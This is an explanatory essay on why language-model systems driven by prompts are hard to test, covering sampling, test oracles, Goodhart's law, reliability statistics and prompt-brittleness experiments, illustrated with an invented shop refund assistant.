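# Why systems built on prompts are hard to test, and how they fail: brittleness, missing specifications and Goodhart's law

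## What prompt-engineered systems are and what it means to test them

A prompt-engineered system is a software product whose behaviour comes mainly from written instructions to a large language model. The same model can answer a shop's customers, summarise contracts or write code. Developers usually don't train the model further, but give it a page or so of plain language about the job.

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. The practice was developed for code and relies on assumptions that programmers rarely need to state, such as that the same input gives the same output and that somebody can write down the right output beforehand. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) argues that applications built on language models violate nearly all of these assumptions. Outputs vary between runs, many different sentences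 can be equally correct, users' expectations often go unwritten, and the company that supplies the model may update it without marking the change. Much of this results from how a model produces text.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In an illustrative example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. More precisely, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are roughly whole words, but a twelve-word German title in the same chapter takes 27 tokens.

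To write text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. If the draw gives "all", the next distribution puts 0.77 on "the", 0.17 on "your" and small amounts on other words. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A 200-token answer takes 200 such draws, each conditional on everything before it, so one unlikely word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

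A setting called temperature, written T, controls how much randomness enters each draw. The network computes a raw score s(w) for every token w, and the software turns scores into probabilities with a formula that appears in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

The sum runs over every token w′ in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own distribution stands. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and higher ones narrow them. If the textbook's four words were the whole vocabulary, the arithmetic would come out like this:

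| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and in theory it makes the output repeatable. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample at temperature 3 in which a sentence about a professor on the phone drifts to Moscow within a few lines. Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most probable ones up to a chosen share of the total probability.

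A model follows instructions partly because its training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a probable continuation of a question. The rest comes from instruction tuning, a further round of training on instructions paired with suitable responses. An instruction is part of the text on which the model's probabilities depend, and training has made compliant continuations likely, but the model does not execute the instruction as a processor executes a line of code.

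The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it as "silently prepended to any user text". When a customer types a question, the model receives one long text: a marker that opens the developer's part, the instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, and the question.

The software that assembles this text is part of the harness, the ordinary code around the model. The harness also runs the model's tools and manages its memory. A tool is a function that the model calls by generating a request in an agreed format. The harness parses the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides LLM applications into three layers: an outer shell of interfaces, tools and retries; a middle layer that composes the final prompt; and the model at the core. The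 harness, as defined here, includes the first two. Each layer is less predictable than the one outside it and takes more resources to test.

### An invented example: the refund assistant

Suppose an online kitchenware shop runs a chat assistant. The shop is invented, and so is its six-line system prompt:

```
1  You are the customer assistant of an online kitchenware shop.
2  Be friendly and keep your answers short.
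3  Look up the order before you discuss a refund.
4  Refund an item if it is unused and arrived no more than 30 days ago.
5  Never refund gift cards.
6  If you cannot help, pass the customer to a member of staff.
```

The harness offers the model three tools: one finds an order, one issues a refund and one hands the chat to a person.

A programmer could write the rule in line 4 as a function instead:

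```python
def refund_due(days_since_delivery, unused):
    return unused and days_since_delivery <= 30
```

A unit test runs one small piece of a program by itself and compares the result with the expected one. Here three would do:

```python
assert refund_due(30, True)
assert not refund_due(31, True)
assert not refund_due(5, False)
```

The first two establish where the boundary is. Because the function contains a single comparison, anyone who reads it can see that day 12 will give the same result as day 30. The results also hold until somebody edits the function, so a new greeting on the website cannot change them.

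Line 4 of the prompt can't be run without the other five lines, the model and a customer. A test therefore has to set up a whole situation, such as a fake order that arrived thirty days ago and a customer message that reads, "I never opened the frying pan, can I send it back?" The assistant then writes a reply, and the tester has to decide what to compare it with. Ma and colleagues point out that a check of the form "expected == actual" is hard to apply to natural language. For example, "Your refund is on its way" and "Done, you'll have the money by Friday" may both be fine.

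A test can avoid this problem by checking what the assistant does and ignoring what it writes. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), by two engineers writing for Google, includes a short example. The test sends an assistant a question about the weather in a Californian town and passes if the assistant calls the web-search tool, whatever it then writes. The shop's version would pass if the assistant called the refund tool for the frying pan.

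That is a real test, but a pass means less than it did for the function. It shows only that one draw from the distribution, for one phrasing of the request, led to a refund. An assistant that refunds the pan in only nine runs out of ten will usually pass a single run. The result also applies only to the version of the prompt that was tested. All six lines affect the same probabilities, so an edit to line 2, about tone, could in principle change who gets a refund.

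The shop could avoid some of this by putting `refund_due` inside the refund tool, so that the harness rejects any request that breaks the rule. This is often the sensible design. Ordinary unit tests would then cover the payment, but not the conversation. The assistant could still tell an eligible customer that no refund is possible and never call the tool.

### What a test needs

Every test compares a system's behaviour with a specification, a statement of what the system should do. For the function, the specification is the shop's refund policy, and the code is an attempt to carry it out. The assistant's prompt tends to serve as both, since it drives the product and is often also the only written account of what the product is for. A tester can't check an instruction like "Be friendly" without more detail. Commey suggests breaking such words into checkable properties. For example, a "helpful"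 support assistant might be one that answers within five seconds, gives the customer a next step and avoids jargon. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, since another shop could choose three different properties and also call them helpfulness.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. In the unit tests above, it is a comparison with true or false. For the assistant, it will usually be several checks. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a set of checks for an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund. Code confirms that the ticket is resolved, that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the amount was at most 100. The conversation is limited to ten turns. A different kind of grader judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. The guide also separates the transcript of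 a conversation from its outcome. This distinction matters for refunds because an assistant can write that the money is on its way when the payment system has no record of it.

The grader for empathy is an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. Unlike string comparison, it can grade open-ended prose, and it costs far less than a human grader. But the judge is also a prompt-engineered system, so its own prompt and output need checking. Anthropic describes such judges as non-deterministic and says they need to be calibrated against human graders.

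An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test inputs with a way of scoring the outputs. The shop's set might contain forty customer messages with matching order records, where half the customers deserve a refund. If all of them did, an assistant that refunds everybody would get full marks. Practitioners keep these sets small. Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and Commey puts the working range at 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. Any such set is a sample, since customers can type far more messages than anyone could try.

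The test set becomes a regression test when developers run it again after a change to check whether something that worked has broken. The change may be a new line in the prompt, a different tool or a new version of the model. For code, one failed regression test is normally enough to stop a release. For the assistant, a single failure may be due to chance, and Mullen and Gunderman advise tracking pass rates over batches of runs instead of blocking a change because of one noisy run.

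Repeated runs can be summarized by the average success rate or by pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on the same task in all of k attempts. If an assistant handles a task correctly 75% of the time and the attempts are independent, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Now suppose the assistant always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the others. Its average is still 75%, but its pass^3 averaged over the tasks is about 56%, because the failures are concentrated in half of the tasks. For a shop, pass^k is arguably more useful than the average, because each customer expects the shop's rules to hold for them.

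### Goodhart's law

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on estimates of how the quantity of money in Britain moved with incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. The following year the Bank stopped directly limiting lending, partly on the argument that interest rates could control money growth instead. Within about two years, the relationship no longer held for the broad measure of money. Goodhart attributed much of this to the policy change itself, which had led banks to compete for deposits.

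Goodhart stated the idea, half in jest, in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law, and it was republished in a collection as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. A teaching text from Lancaster University gives the example of a government that restricts the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth, only for people to marry and have children without rings.

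The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, adapting a line by Keith Hoskin from the year before. Her version is easier to remember, but Goodhart's original describes the mechanism better. It concerns two quantities that moved together while nobody was trying to change either, such as a test score and the quality of a product. Later writers have distinguished several varieties of the law.

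A proxy score is the measurable score that people optimise in place of the quality they want. For the refund assistant, one example is the share of chats that end without a handover to staff. This is a reasonable rough indicator, since a customer whose problem is solved doesn't need a person. Suppose the shop sets a target for it, and a developer changes line 6 to "Pass the customer to staff only as a last resort". The score goes up, but the rise may include both customers who got what they needed and customers who gave up and closed the window, since the score doesn't distinguish between them.

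Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a system does well on the examples its developers tuned it on and badly on fresh ones. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training models from human preferences, explains that in over-optimisation the proxy score really does improve, even on data held back from training, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. The shop could test its new line 6 on a thousand fresh chats and see the same improvement, because the fault is in what the score measures.

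### Three different failures

Suppose a customer used a new kettle once, found that it leaked, and asked for a refund on day 10, but the assistant refused. At least three things could have gone wrong, and each needs a different fix.

The refusal may depend on wording. A developer could rewrite line 4 as "If an unused item arrived 30 days ago or less, refund it". This is a semantics-preserving change, meaning that the task and the correct answer stay the same. If the assistant's decisions shift anyway, the system is brittle. Brittleness, or prompt sensitivity, is the degree to which results change under such edits. Measuring it takes care because results also vary between runs of the same prompt. If one wording gives eight refunds in ten runs and the other gives six, two batches with an identical prompt could easily differ by as much.

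Or the prompt may not settle the case. Line 4 covers unused items, but none of the six lines covers faulty ones. One assistant could refuse a refund because the kettle is used, another could grant it because the kettle leaks, and both would satisfy the prompt as written. This is underspecification, the omission of requirements that matter. The function has the same gap, but `refund_due(10, False)` returns false every time, and a programmer can see that by reading one line. With the prompt, the result depends on the model's training and on random sampling. Even if the model gave the same answer every time, the shop would not have chosen that answer.

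The last possibility is that the assistant used to pass such cases to staff under line 6, and stopped when the developer rewrote that line to raise the score. Rewording line 4 would not reveal this, and a written policy on faulty goods might not prevent it while the target stayed in place. Someone would have to read the chats scored as successes and check whether the customers got what they were owed.

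## The theoretical case against exhaustive and deterministic testing

The argument that prompt-engineered systems are hard to test has four premises: customers can type more messages than anyone could try, nothing guarantees that similar messages get similar treatment, many different answers are acceptable, and editing one line of the prompt can affect every behaviour. All four are roughly true, but some are also true of ordinary software, which people test with reasonable success. Each premise therefore supports the argument only to the extent that it distinguishes a prompt from a program.

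### Counting the inputs

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token messages, each about one sentence long. Almost all of them are gibberish, so this count exaggerates the problem. But even if a customer has only ten sensible choices at each position, 10²⁰ messages remain, and testing a million per second would take about three million years. The input also includes the order record and the earlier conversation.

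Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ of them (about 3 × 10³⁸). *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) works through a command that searches a file for a pattern. The pattern can be almost any string and the file almost any text, so this small program has at least as many inputs as the refund assistant. Ostrand and Balcer still test it with a manageable list of cases. A huge input space rules out exhaustive testing, but that only becomes a serious problem if testers can no longer choose a few inputs to represent the rest.

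### Classes of input that the code treats alike

Testers usually divide the inputs into classes and test one or two members of each. This assumes that members of a class are, in Ostrand and Balcer's words, "essentially the same for the purposes of testing". In their example of a sorting program, the tester separates empty arrays, arrays with one element, arrays with 2 to 100 elements and longer arrays. A tester who knows that the program allocates memory in blocks of 256 would add a case at exactly 256 and cases on either side. Some of the boundaries therefore come from the specification and some from knowledge of the code.

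A tester can read the code of the shop's `refund_due` function and see that it puts day 12 and day 30 in the same class, so a test of day 30 can stand in for day 12. The shop's policy also puts these two customer messages in one class: "I never opened the frying pan, can I send it back?" and "pan still sealed, changed my mind, refund pls". But the model processes them as different sequences of tokens with different scores, and a tester can't read a line of code to confirm that both lead to a refund. They probably do, because training exposes models to many ways of making the same request, but a tester has to measure that regularity and can't deduce it from the code.

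Even for ordinary code, it is risky to assume that one test can stand for a whole class of inputs. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on every member or fails on every member. They show that perfectly homogeneous classes amount to a proof. Group the inputs by the output that the program gives, group them again by the output that the specification requires, and intersect the two groupings. One test is then enough to determine whether the program is correct for every input in an intersection. The program is correct exactly when all the intersections with mismatched outputs are empty, but testing can't establish that they are. For example, if a program sorts triangles into types, a tester can confirm that it labels one equilateral triangle correctly without learning whether it also prints "equilateral"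 for some triangle that is only isosceles. A tester who knew enough about the program to construct perfect classes would learn nothing more from the tests, and any other classes can hide failures.

Hamlet and Taylor still consider classes essential for finding faults, particularly those that are catastrophic but too rare to turn up in a random sample. The shop can use classes this way too, with test cases for gift cards, for days 30 and 31, and for faulty goods. But it can't inspect the model to check whether it handles all the inputs in a class alike.

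Coverage measures have a related problem. Software testers count the statements or branches that their tests execute, which at least shows which parts no test has reached. But every message to the assistant passes through all six lines of the prompt, so a single test would achieve full coverage by that measure. Ma and colleagues suggest converting prompts into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, clustering the vectors and testing in every cluster. This spreads the tests across topics, but it can't show that a cluster is homogeneous. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and developers rely on their own judgement for each project.

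### Many acceptable answers

The difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour, which testers call the oracle problem, is much older than language models. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) traced the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden and collected 694 publications on oracles and related topics published between 1978 and 2012.

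They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general no oracle is both. Suppose the shop compares the assistant's reply with a stored sentence, "Your refund is on its way". For a case where that sentence is right, the check is sound, but it is so incomplete that it would reject nearly every good reply. A check that looks only for a call to the refund tool is much more complete, but it isn't sound, because it would accept a conversation in which the assistant refunds the pan and then wrongly tells the customer that the money will arrive within the hour.

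Huo and colleagues write that correctness for agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued". One query can have several good answers, and a product manager may need a different one from a technical lead. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies, many of which test whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs instead of judging single answers.

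This problem is separate from randomness. Greedy decoding would in theory make the assistant answer the same prompt word for word the same way each time, but the tester would still have to decide whether the reply was acceptable, with no answer written beforehand to compare it with.

Much conventional software has no exact oracle either. Barr and colleagues observe that most industrial testers lack formal specifications and have to check outputs by hand. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as "heuristic devices" that sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision. Systems built on prompts differ largely in how much of their output lacks an exact oracle. Every result of `refund_due` has one, and so do the assistant's tool calls if the shop has decided what should happen, but the assistant's conversation doesn't.

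### One edited line

Ostrand and Balcer's method begins by breaking a specification into functional units that can be tested independently. This greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose a system has six rules, each with ten classes of situation. If the rules don't interact, 60 tests cover every class. If any rule can affect any other, there are 10⁶ combinations to test.

A function such as `refund_due` uses only its arguments, so its behaviour is independent of the code around it. The lines of a prompt aren't separated this way, so editing one can change the behaviour that another controls.

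Commey measured one case where the interference was large. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, had to answer from supplied documents and cite them. When Commey added general-purpose rules to the user's prompt, the number of passes fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. In the same experiments, stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction for both models tested. Commey generated the thirty cases from a smaller handwritten set, so they are not independent, and the edit added several rules at once. The result is good evidence that such damage happens, but it tells us little about how often.

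Isolation in code is imperfect too, since two functions that share a database can break each other. Developers of prompt-engineered systems can recover some isolation by dividing the assistant into separate model calls with short prompts, or by putting the refund rule inside the refund tool. Faults can still spread between the parts. Ma and colleagues describe how a formatting error in the ordinary code can produce a faulty prompt, which then produces a bad answer.

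### Dijkstra's objection

Both losses, of classes and of modules, occur because a prompt, unlike a program, isn't a formal text. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) considers the proposal that people should instruct machines in their native languages, with the machine taking on more of the work. He doubts that this would make life easier for the person. He argues that communicating across an interface is itself work, so the total amount of work isn't fixed, and a badly chosen interface can increase it for both sides.

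Formal notation keeps the interface narrow. A formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in prose. Dijkstra cites the history of mathematics as evidence. He argues that Greek mathematics stalled because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress resumed with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. He concludes that the naturalness of ordinary language amounts to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

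Dijkstra's suspicion that such machines would be as hard to build as to use looks wrong now, since companies have built them and people use them without training. His point about nonsense has held up better. Python stops with an error message if a programmer forgets one of the arguments to `refund_due`. But if the shop tells its assistant "Never refund gift cards" and a colleague later adds "Always refund unwanted gifts", the model produces an answer without reporting an error.

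Formal code can still omit cases. `refund_due` has no case for a leaking kettle, but it runs without an error. Ostrand and Balcer's observation is perhaps more useful here than Dijkstra's. They found that natural-language specifications were often incomplete, ambiguous or self-contradictory, and noted that translating one into a structured form exposes the gaps, because the tester has to ask what the writer meant. Programmers often have the same conversation when they turn a policy into code, but a shop can paste its policy into a prompt without having it.

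### What a clean test run establishes

If testers can't reason from a prompt's text to the system's behaviour, they have to rely more heavily on statistics. Suppose each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to the conventional 5% and solve for p:

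(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 3,000 clean tests, p comes to about 0.001, or 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, a system with a perfect test record could therefore fail 1,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show which.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at a million conversations |
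|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The top two rows show the smallest and largest evaluation sets Commey recommends, but Commey says sets this small can't be used to estimate reliability in production. A single failure would also loosen the bound. With one failure in 3,000 tests, failure rates up to about 0.16% remain plausible.

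This derivation also holds for nondeterministic systems, because the probability p includes both the chance that a customer sends an awkward message and the chance that the model samples a bad answer to it. But it requires test inputs that come from the same distribution as real use, because p is an average over that distribution. Suppose 2% of customers write about faulty goods and the assistant mishandles a tenth of those conversations. The overall failure rate is then 0.2%, or 2,000 failures a day. A test set with no messages about faulty goods will miss all of these failures, however large it is.

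Tests designed to find faults are useful for that purpose, but they have the opposite bias, so their failure rate is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use. Hamlet and Taylor also warn that once developers have corrected the faults a test exposed, there is no reason to think that passing it means much. This applies directly to evaluation sets, so a prompt that a developer has edited until it passes all 200 cases hasn't passed 200 independent tests. The shop also can't reach 3,000 independent tests by running thirty messages a hundred times each, because that would reveal a lot about the model's answers to those thirty messages and very little about its answers to any others.

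The bound also depends on the oracle. If an LLM judge misses half of all failures, the tester sees a failure rate of p/2, and the bound doubles to 6/n.

### The 1993 results on ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers had already met this problem in a far more demanding form. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much a clean test record could contribute to confidence in meeting it. Their method is Bayesian, meaning that an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior belief, the probability of surviving a further time t after t₀ hours without failure is:

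R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has even odds of running for another thousand. To have the same odds of running for a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

The formula also holds approximately for conversations. After 3,000 tests without a failure, this observer would put the chance that the next 3,000 conversations all succeed at about 50%. A system that handles a million conversations a day gets through 3,000 in a little over four minutes. The chance of a whole day without a failure would be 3,000/1,003,000, or about 0.3%.

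Littlewood and Strigini show that an engineer who tests a system for a thousand hours and claims a median of a million hours to failure must essentially have believed the claim before testing. They look for sources that could justify such a belief, including a developer's track record, formal proofs and redundancy, and find that each helps only modestly. Redundancy is the most instructive case for language models. When separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Developers who use a second model to check the first should expect something similar. If each model fails on 1% of messages and they tend to fail on the same ones, both will fail on more than 0.01% of messages.

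In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center calculated test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

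They also tried extrapolating from the failures that testers see. Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's failure rate as developers remove bugs, then project the curve forward. In one program the rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted curve implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take around 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that a curve fitted to six points still holds at failure rates eleven orders of magnitude lower. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers find the frequent faults early and the rare ones remain. In data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times.

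A kitchenware shop doesn't need aviation standards, and by the same mathematics, a more modest standard requires less testing. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even the aviation target takes only 16 days. A shop with 100 conversations a day could run a month's worth as tests before launch, although a person or a program would have to judge the results. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

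Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They argued that cheap computing now permits far more testing, so the limit on confidence is now how far engineers can trust the test equipment and the oracle. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. How much a tester can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

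Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is another long run without failures. A programmer can sometimes argue that a repair to one module leaves the others alone, but that argument isn't available for a prompt. On a strict reading, every edit therefore resets n to zero, and a team that edits its prompt weekly never has more than a week of evidence. Most developers would assume that correcting a spelling mistake changes very little. That may be a good prior belief, but the earlier tests don't establish it.

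### The reply from ordinary software

A defender of existing practice could accept all of these calculations and reply that conventional software has the same problems. Nobody has exhaustively tested a word processor. The 1993 papers are about conventional code, and so is Hamlet and Taylor's attack on equivalence classes. Most industrial testers have never had a complete oracle. Conventional test suites also contain flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the program, and Huo and colleagues compare the behaviour of agents to these tests. Development teams rerun the tests, use their judgement and release the product.

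Littlewood and Strigini stress that software is discontinuous. An engineer who loads a beam beyond its normal stress can infer that it will hold under less, but a program can handle a million inputs and fail on the next for no visible reason. The assistant's defender can reply that a language model might do better here, since its training covers many phrasings of the same request, while a conventional parser may reject a file over one missing comma. The defender can also compare the assistant with the shop's staff, whom nobody tests exhaustively either. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar comparison for surgical robots, where a moderately dependable machine could reduce risk because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often.

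This reply defeats the argument from the size of the input space, but it is weaker against the other premises because developers of conventional software have never relied on testing alone. They also read the code to see which inputs follow the same path and which parts an edit can reach. The comparison with flaky tests also has limits. Ma and colleagues note that variation in conventional software usually comes from causes such as concurrency or external services, which engineers can analyse and control. A model with a temperature above zero produces its output by random sampling.

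When an ordinary program fails, a programmer can usually rerun the failing input, watch it fail, make a repair and watch it pass. But if the assistant mishandles a certain message one time in five, a single rerun would still pass 80% of the time after a repair that did nothing. It would take 14 reruns to bring the chance that they all pass despite a useless repair below 5%.

Developers never had exhaustive testing, so prompts do not take it away. But where behaviour depends on the prompt, developers can no longer tell by reading which inputs will be treated the same way, or rely on one rule not affecting another. Exact comparison and repeatability are only weakened, because exact checks still work on tool calls and database records, and batches of runs can replace single runs at a higher price. The statistical bound applies to both prompts and code, but developers have less other evidence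 about how a prompt will behave. Moving a rule from the prompt into ordinary code lets developers check it by reading and isolates it from other rules, which is a good reason to do so wherever the rule is precise enough to code.

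## Experiments that change a prompt's wording or format

Developers can measure brittleness by rewording or reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning, running the same questions again and comparing the scores. Most published experiments of this kind use benchmarks, which are public test sets with known answers.

### Early results on formats and paraphrases

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts. For example, the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:" can be written in capitals, and the parts of the prompt can be separated by a line break or by two vertical bars. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates such variants and estimates the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats. With ten formats for each of 53 classification tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage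 points and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Formatting also affected which model looked better. When either the 13B or the 70B version of LLaMA-2 led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other version led by at least two points in another format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one format could have honestly reported either model as better.

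In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions. They used GPT-3.5 to write about 5,000 paraphrases and removed the faulty ones by hand. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, they found two wordings that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Those pairs are extremes from around 200 wordings per task, each scored on only 100 samples, so chance explains some of the disagreement. A test across all the wordings is better evidence, and it found significant differences in 21 of the 25 tasks.

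### Brittlebench

Most of these models were small, and all of them are now old. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested whether larger and more recent models had outgrown the problem. They applied fifteen kinds of change, in four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, deleted function words such as "of", merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces.
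- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question.
- **Additions:** a persona, an emotional phrase, or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** new vocabulary, new sentence structure, or a free rewrite.

Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The other two are GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which tests code writing. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three Llama models (two with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion) and three models from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. The changes apply to the question, not the developer's standing instructions. In the kitchenware shop, they would be more like a customer's hurried typing than a developer's rewrite of line 4.

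Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether the four riskiest changes (typos, deletions, merges and splits) kept the information needed to reach the same answer. GPT-5 found five failures in 2,400 samples. The failures involved phrases such as "greater than", where a small edit can destroy the logic of a question. Three human experts labelled a smaller set and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time.

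This careful check shows only that a reader could still recover the answer. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, which is a higher error rate than most people's typing has. The check also covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks. On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, largely because the model copied the damaged words into its code. A space inside a variable name stops a program from running, so for code these edits arguably change the task.

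### Losses by kind of change

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 78.6 | 74.0 | 43.5 |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 | −9.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 | −9.4 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | −1.9 | −0.8 | −21.6 |
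| Added persona | −1.0 | −4.0 | −14.8 |
| New sentence structure | −0.4 | −5.7 | +1.8 |

Typos lowered every model's score more than any of the paraphrases did. Claude and the six open models lost at most 1.2 points from any paraphrase, but between 4 and 9 from typos. GPT-5 lost more from the paraphrases, 4.6 to 5.7 points, although the uncertainty is large. Its losses varied so much between benchmarks that the 95% interval for its worst paraphrase runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

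GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewrite may make a question easier by standardising its language. A person's clumsy rewrite of a prompt might hurt performance more, so it is too early to conclude that most models are no longer sensitive to rewording.

Romanou and colleagues report average losses of up to about 21%. This appears to be the effect of quotation marks on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, a relative loss of about half. With worked examples in the prompt, the same change lowered its accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so confusion about the subject matter doesn't easily explain a score of 10.7%. More likely, the scoring software couldn't find an answer in many of the replies.

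The summary figures also report the worst change in each group, which exaggerates the typical loss. If six harmless changes each shift a score by random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the worst of the six will appear to lower the score by about 1.3 points on average, and the worst of three by about 0.8. The word-level group has six changes and the others have three, so this method slightly exaggerates the harm of word-level changes relative to the others. The bias is too small to explain the gap between typos and paraphrases, and it doesn't affect the individual figures in the table.

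### How much of the variation comes from wording

A benchmark score can vary because some questions are harder than others or because the same question succeeds in one wording and fails in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

Var(Y) = variance between questions' average scores + average variance within a question across wordings

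The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total. Take two questions, each asked in four wordings:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

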